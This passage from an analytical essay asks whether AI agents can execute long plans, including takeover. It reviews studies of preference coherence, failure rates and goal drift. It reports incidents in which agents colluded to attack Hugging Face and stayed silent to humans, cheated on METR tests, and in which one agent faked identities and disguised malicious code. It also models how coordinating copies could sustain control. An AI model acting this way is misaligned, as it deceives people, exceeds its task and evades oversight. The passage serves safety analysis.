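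They then asked questions without listing options, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the fitted utilities helped predict these answers too, but were often wrong.

Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper expected goals that nobody trained for to vary between copies. This result counts against that expectation because the unintended ranking was stable enough to measure, although a ranking may not amount to a goal.

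#### Steady today, different next year

One of their findings suggests that capable models could have orderly preferences and still abandon their plans. The models chose between $1,000 immediately and various amounts after a delay of up to five years. The more capable a model was, the better its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. People also tend to discount the future this way.

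If an agent reapplies the same hyperbolic discount curve each day, its preferences will change as time passes. Suppose the agent divides the value of any reward by 1 + 0.1*n*, where *n* is the number of months until the reward arrives.

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 six months later | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered now | $1,000 | $938 | $1,000 |
| Offered for two years' time | $294 | $375 | $1,500 |

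Like the gym-goer, the agent plans today to wait for the $1,500, but in two years it will take the $1,000 instead. Questions asked on a single day would not reveal this reversal. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about choices between money now and money later, so they did not observe a model reversing its choice in this way.

### Does the consistency survive harder tests?

Models' choices often depend on how researchers ask. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* cites several earlier studies in which the order of the options or the wording of the question affected a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues pooled answers from both orders of the options, which can hide the effect of order. A model that always chooses the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so it will look indifferent between the outcomes when it is responding only to their order.

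But wording and order don't explain all of the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings* asked seven models to choose between every pair of options in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the options. Even within a single wording and order, the choices did not fit one ranking with random noise. In one set of dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

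The study suggests that a model may contain several consistent rankings and switch between them on different occasions, much like the model in Goldstein's money pump. The number of rankings varied a lot by model and task. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for judging which jokes were funnier, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the dilemmas.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) casts some doubt on this explanation. It gave models 12 sets of moral choices that differed in severity and order of presentation. No model chose as if drawing at random from several consistent rankings in more than half of its sets. A looser rule based on a single ranking fitted every model best, but no model satisfied any rule in all 12 sets. The two studies may not conflict, since several rankings plus some noise can predict choices better than one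 ranking does, even if they don't fit the choices exactly.

Models appear more consistent in simple economic choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found few preference cycles when models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. This method measures the preference a model has before it reasons, which may differ from the one it would act on after reasoning.

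#### Making a good option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a more demanding test. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a new bicycle should also prefer a week in Rome with better weather to the bicycle. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

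A model passed a comparison if it chose each better version of an outcome at least as often as any worse one. On average, models passed about 60% of the time, although they picked the better version 97% of the time when shown two versions of the same outcome side by side. Among the three GPT-5.4 models, larger ones were not reliably more consistent, but reasoning made all three more consistent.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
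|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

Reasoning doesn't help every model, since GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge from scale, though they note that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate large ones.

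The test is strict because a single fall anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model with an 8% chance of a fall at each of the six steps would pass only about 60% of the time. Some failures would also give a trader nothing to exploit. For example, a model that chooses the Rome trip over the bicycle 90% of the time, but the sunnier trip over the bicycle only 80% of the time, fails the test even though it usually chooses either trip over the bicycle.

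The test can also be too easy, because a model that chose every version equally often would pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its choices changed very little from one version to the next. It could tell which version was better when it saw two side by side, but it may often have ignored the difference when comparing either one with something else.

Ajayi and colleagues have therefore shown that rare cycles among random outcomes don't guarantee consistency among similar ones, but not that capable models have as many cycles as weak ones. To show that, researchers would have to count the cycles on the ladders and compare many more models.

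### From stated preferences to work

A model can state a preference without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two pieces of professional work and began it, and the researchers stopped it without warning after 300 tokens.

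Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. They used a different measure of capability because many of their models score too high on MMLU to be distinguished by it. The trend seems fairly likely to be real, but 20 models is a small sample.

Some of the preferences were inconvenient for the people assigning the work. For example, more capable models more often chose the shorter version of tedious tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. Wang and colleagues think training doesn't easily explain this, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

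Even a consistent preference may not make a model try harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to enter a competition with essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

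Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the better outcome 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred their work 77% of the time when the instructions urged effort. The models also seemed to process the information about the prizes, because their work was worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful.

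Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or already worked as hard as a normal request called for. But the result makes it harder to infer from consistent answers that a model is motivated to seek power. A model might consistently rank a future in which it has more computing power above one in which it has less, yet never act to bring it about.

### Consistent wants and inconsistent work

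Studies of preferences and studies of errors measure different things, so an AI system's preferences can become steadier while its errors become relatively more varied. For example, a system could always prefer more servers to fewer, yet get a different part of the rental form wrong each time.

The methods also treat variation differently. When Mazeika and colleagues checked how well a utility function predicted a model's choices, they counted only which option the model chose more often. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time. A utility function that ranks A first, B second and C third predicts all three usual choices, so it gets a perfect score. But if someone asks the model about each pair once, its three answers have a 21% chance of forming a cycle. Hägele and colleagues do measure this kind of variation.

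Preferences matter for takeover because they could give many copies of a model the same lasting motive. More capable models do seem to have fewer preference cycles, so money pumps are less likely to stop them. But nobody has shown that the preferences measured in these tests drive what models do over weeks of work, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that they may not.

Whether errors ruin an AI system's plan depends on how many it makes and whether it can recover from them, not on what share of them is random. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, larger models made fewer errors, even on the hardest questions, where their error-incoherence did not fall. A company that wanted to know whether an AI system could carry out a ten-step plan would learn more from the system's failure rate at each step than from its error-incoherence.

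Neither kind of study tests Carlsmith's condition directly. He asks whether a system that chooses a plan will keep to it, whereas these experiments mostly compare answers to separate questions. A model that gives the same answer in 30 short conversations could still lose track of its purpose halfway through a long one, and a model that gives 30 different answers could still follow through on each choice.

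## Can an agent whose priorities shift carry out a long plan?

Execution coherence, Carlsmith's name for behaving consistently enough to carry out a chosen plan, gets harder as plans get longer. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of finishing a 500-step plan is only about 0.7%:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its chance of ruining the plan at any one step is then only 0.1%, and its chance of finishing is about 61%:

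0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none of them would do equally well.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the agent can repair a mistake at any step. A plan to take power would probably include some steps where the agent cannot repair a mistake. Suppose engineers would catch the agent after a mistake at any of 100 steps. Its chance of finishing then falls from 61% to about 25%, even if it repairs nine out of ten mistakes at the other steps.

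Errors may also cluster in some attempts, which can help the agent. Suppose its chance of failing at each step is 0.2% on half of its attempts and 1.8% on the other half, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands the task at the start. The average is still 1%. But without any repairs, the agent now completes 500 steps about 18% of the time, because the attempts with the lower failure rate succeed 37% of the time.

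A change of priorities is harder for an agent to correct than a mistake. An agent that mistypes a server's address is still trying to reach the server, so it has a reason to look for the error. If reaching the server is no longer a priority, the agent has no reason to correct anything, and it will return to the plan only if its priorities change back or something reminds it.

Whether shifting priorities ruin a long plan depends on whether the plan can survive interruptions. Suppose that on each day of work the agent has a 5% chance of setting the plan aside, and on each day away it has a 20% chance of returning to it. It will spend about 80% of its days on the plan, so 100 days of work will take about 125 days. But if missing a single day ruins the plan, the agent has only about a 0.6% chance of finishing.

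### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how real agents fail, using results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had given agents 170 tasks, many of them in software, and timed people doing the same tasks. It summarised each agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

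Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long a human would take. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so he describes each agent by its half-life, *h*. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. People who need more reliability would have to give it much shorter tasks.

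| Success rate required | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

The best model in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. He took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that an agent has to succeed at all of them, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

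People did better than this model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, yet succeeded at more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord puts the model's prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, though 12 hours is eight half-lives, which would give only 0.4%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

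#### Why the curves can't settle it

In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If he is right, long plans would be more feasible, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be past the period when it was most likely to fail.

Zhao argues that time-horizon curves can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest. It will complete 58% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its risk of failure is constant within every task, but seems to fall with time because the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task carried the same constant risk, an agent that completed 58% of one-hour tasks would complete only about 1% of eight-hour tasks.

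Running the same tasks again can show whether an agent's risk of failure per minute changes during a task. In Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding twice at a task of length *t* equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*, where *k* is 1 if the risk per minute stays constant, less than 1 if it falls, and more than 1 if it rises. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task.

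Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring a model to succeed in all four runs shortened its 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 on average. A constant risk would have shortened it by a factor of four, so *k* is about 1.6, which indicates a rising risk. Zhao's own estimates also point to a rising risk for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

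Agents might actually become more likely to fail the longer they work. But human working time could also be a poor guide to difficulty, so that a model nearly always solves some two-hour tasks and nearly always fails others. When METR ran a model repeatedly on the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Copies of a model may therefore keep failing at the same point in a plan, however many of them try.

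Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing each step. Sinha and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*) gave models a simple artificial task, along with the plan and knowledge they needed, so that the models could fail only in carrying out the plan. The models became less accurate as they took more steps. Seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models had this problem too, though reasoning before answering reduced it.

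If one mistake makes the next more likely, the 61% figure for the self-correcting agent is too high. But Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

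### Longer tasks, harder measurements

METR's time horizons have grown quickly. Ord reported a doubling time of seven months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the chart before METR's November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

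Cheating is one reason. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer instead of solving the task. METR says the model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts.

Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30, and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 57% if they leave out the tasks it cheated on. Its 50% horizon could therefore be shorter or longer than these tasks, depending on how the testers score cheating.

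The November update added much longer tasks and some that required judgement. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover plan would probably need this kind of judgement, because nobody could check automatically whether each step had worked.

Results on more realistic work are also lower. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12% on its benchmark, covering fields such as finance, law and chip design. Tamindir's Turkish article on the benchmark, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, says that agents had up to eight hours for each task and that safety filters lowered some models' scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's data on real research tasks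 show much slower growth between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart.

These figures give some reason to doubt that current agents could complete a very long plan, but they don't show whether agents fail from a lack of skill or a lack of persistence. An agent could fail a legal task because it forgot what it was doing, or because it worked on the right question for eight hours and got the law wrong.

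### Drifting away from a goal

Experiments on goal drift test persistence more directly. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading environment, then exposed them to competing goals. They also tested whether agents returned to the original goal after pursuing another one as a means to it. For example, a company might want an agent to cut its carbon emissions, but first have the agent maximise profit to fund the cuts.

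All the agents drifted more from their goals when they had to adapt over a long period and when messages pressured them to change course. The agents differed a lot, and the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents deep into a long task became more likely to continue patterns in the text in front of them. An agent that has spent weeks maximising profit may therefore keep doing so because it is continuing the pattern of its earlier actions.

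*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same software, argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. If an agent that has drifted from its goals hands a plan to another agent, the second may read the first's record and continue in the wrong direction.

Finishing an assigned task is weak evidence that an agent would persist in a goal of its own. The assigned goal usually stays in the agent's instructions, where the model can read it at every step, and the software around the model prompts it to continue. An unassigned goal has no such support unless the agent writes it down. Better evidence would come from an agent that stopped pursuing an unassigned goal, did unrelated work with no notes, and then returned to it.

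### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

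Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, but they still wanted a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

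OpenAI was not using a scorer of this kind, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. They were making the same mistake about their situation because they had shared it with each other.

#### A purpose that outlasted its agents

The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task and a limited budget. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the second a file of notes, and the second went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

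The agents changed projects readily. On 11 July, one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds left their current work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. The newcomer with the large budget seemed to lose interest after the others failed to find what it was hoping for. So the agents' immediate priorities shifted a great deal, but their wider aim of getting past the scorer lasted for days.

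Their coordination was uneven. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Only the owner was allowed to replace it, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Elsewhere, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated their silence as consent.

Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. One promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. After another agent told it that the results would "save hundreds", it appears to have decided to go ahead. But the agent that first proposed a different series of risky experiments cancelled its own because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

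This was a kind of goal drift, since OpenAI had given each agent a separate task, but many of the agents drifted in the same direction. One of OpenAI's researchers pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations. They may also have taken each other's messages for instructions, so it is hard to say whether helping the group had become a goal of their own.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, at least one almost certainly would have. If the chance had been 0.1%, all of them would have stayed silent about 30% of the time.

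So copies of a model may be much less likely to betray one another than we would expect human conspirators to be. But the agents had no obvious way to contact a person, and they seldom tried to hide from people. They were trying to fool a scorer, and they might have been more divided over a plot against their developers.

The agents never found a general way to get past the scorer. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators were gone by then. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, and the company shut out the remaining agents the next day.

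Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they warn that its reading may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. They also read some messages and reasoning themselves. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but exactly who led whom is less certain.

### Ten runs in 122

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. It had given seven models the task of breaking into simulated computer networks, over 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

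| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to vouch for it. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

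This agent adapted to setbacks and kept to its purpose, as execution coherence requires, but that purpose was to complete the task AISI had given it. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible for some of the agents unless they broke the rules, though others misbehaved when they had everything they needed. According to AISI's technical report, quoted on Willison's weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

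One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could use. Later agents found and used these. As at OpenAI, an agent could contribute to an effort that continued after its own run ended.

### One bad run or many good ones

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of about 8%. If every run had the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, 100 runs would almost certainly include at least one such event:

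1 − (112/122)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

AISI's runs don't fit these assumptions well, because the rate was about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. If runs went wrong together in groups of ten, and each group had an 8% chance of doing so, 100 runs would have only about a 57% chance of including a bad one. Either way, a developer that runs a model thousands of times should expect to see its rare behaviour. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents defying users, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but we can't calculate a rate without the total number of runs.

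Repeated attempts could also make up for unreliable agents. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has only a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-step plan. But if 700 such agents tried, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would finish. That figure holds only if their attempts are independent, but METR's repeated runs suggest that copies often fail at the same tasks.

Failed attempts may also make people more vigilant. If the agents try one after another, and each failure has a 1% chance of leading people to stop the rest, the chance that one of them finishes before people intervene is about 40%. If each failure has a 10% chance of leading people to stop the rest, that drops to about 6%.

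One bad run may be enough for a single harmful act, such as releasing a virus. Lasting control would need many runs that support one another. Some agents would have to keep the computers running while others dealt with people who were trying to regain control. If 20 agents each had an 80% chance of doing their part, and their failures were independent, all 20 would do so only about 1% of the time. But if only 12 were needed, the group would succeed about 99% of the time.

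A group therefore benefits less from its size when its members fail together. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could easily have carried on without a few members, but a large share stopped at the same time.

### Substitutes for a stable agent

Shared notes can help a group finish a plan that no member would be likely to finish alone. Suppose the 500-step plan has ten stages of 50 steps, and when one agent fails a stage, a fresh agent can restart it. Each agent gets through a stage about 61% of the time. With up to three attempts at each stage, the group has about a 53% chance of completing the plan, compared with 0.7% for one agent working alone.

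This assumes that a failed attempt leaves the notes and everything else unchanged. Notes can also spread errors, as happened with the belief in a strict scorer. The agents at OpenAI had trouble with messages that seemed to come from the wrong sender, and on 13 July some of them began signing messages cryptographically. At least one then trusted a signature without checking it.

Common training can partly substitute for notes. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had been using to leave each other messages, erasing all their messages. It started new agents the next day. By the evening of 8 July, the new agents had set up two message boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The new agents had the same training as the earlier ones and similar tasks, so they came up with the same idea again without needing to remember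 the old board.

If a model's unwanted aims come back in this way, the agents pursuing them don't have to last long. A new copy might reach the same conclusion as the previous one and continue the work from that copy's notes. But agents would have to arrive at compatible aims as well as similar methods. The agents at OpenAI all wanted to pass the same kind of test, so they had an unusually good reason to cooperate. Copies with unrelated tasks might gain much less from cooperating.

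Agents also depend on external scaffolding, the software and computers that start them, give them tasks and keep them running. Scaffolding can keep agents following a plan by showing each new one what to do next, but someone else usually owns it. When the coordinators' runs ended on 12 July, they could not restart themselves. A later wave of agents found the message board and copied some of its conventions, but only because OpenAI was still launching agents.
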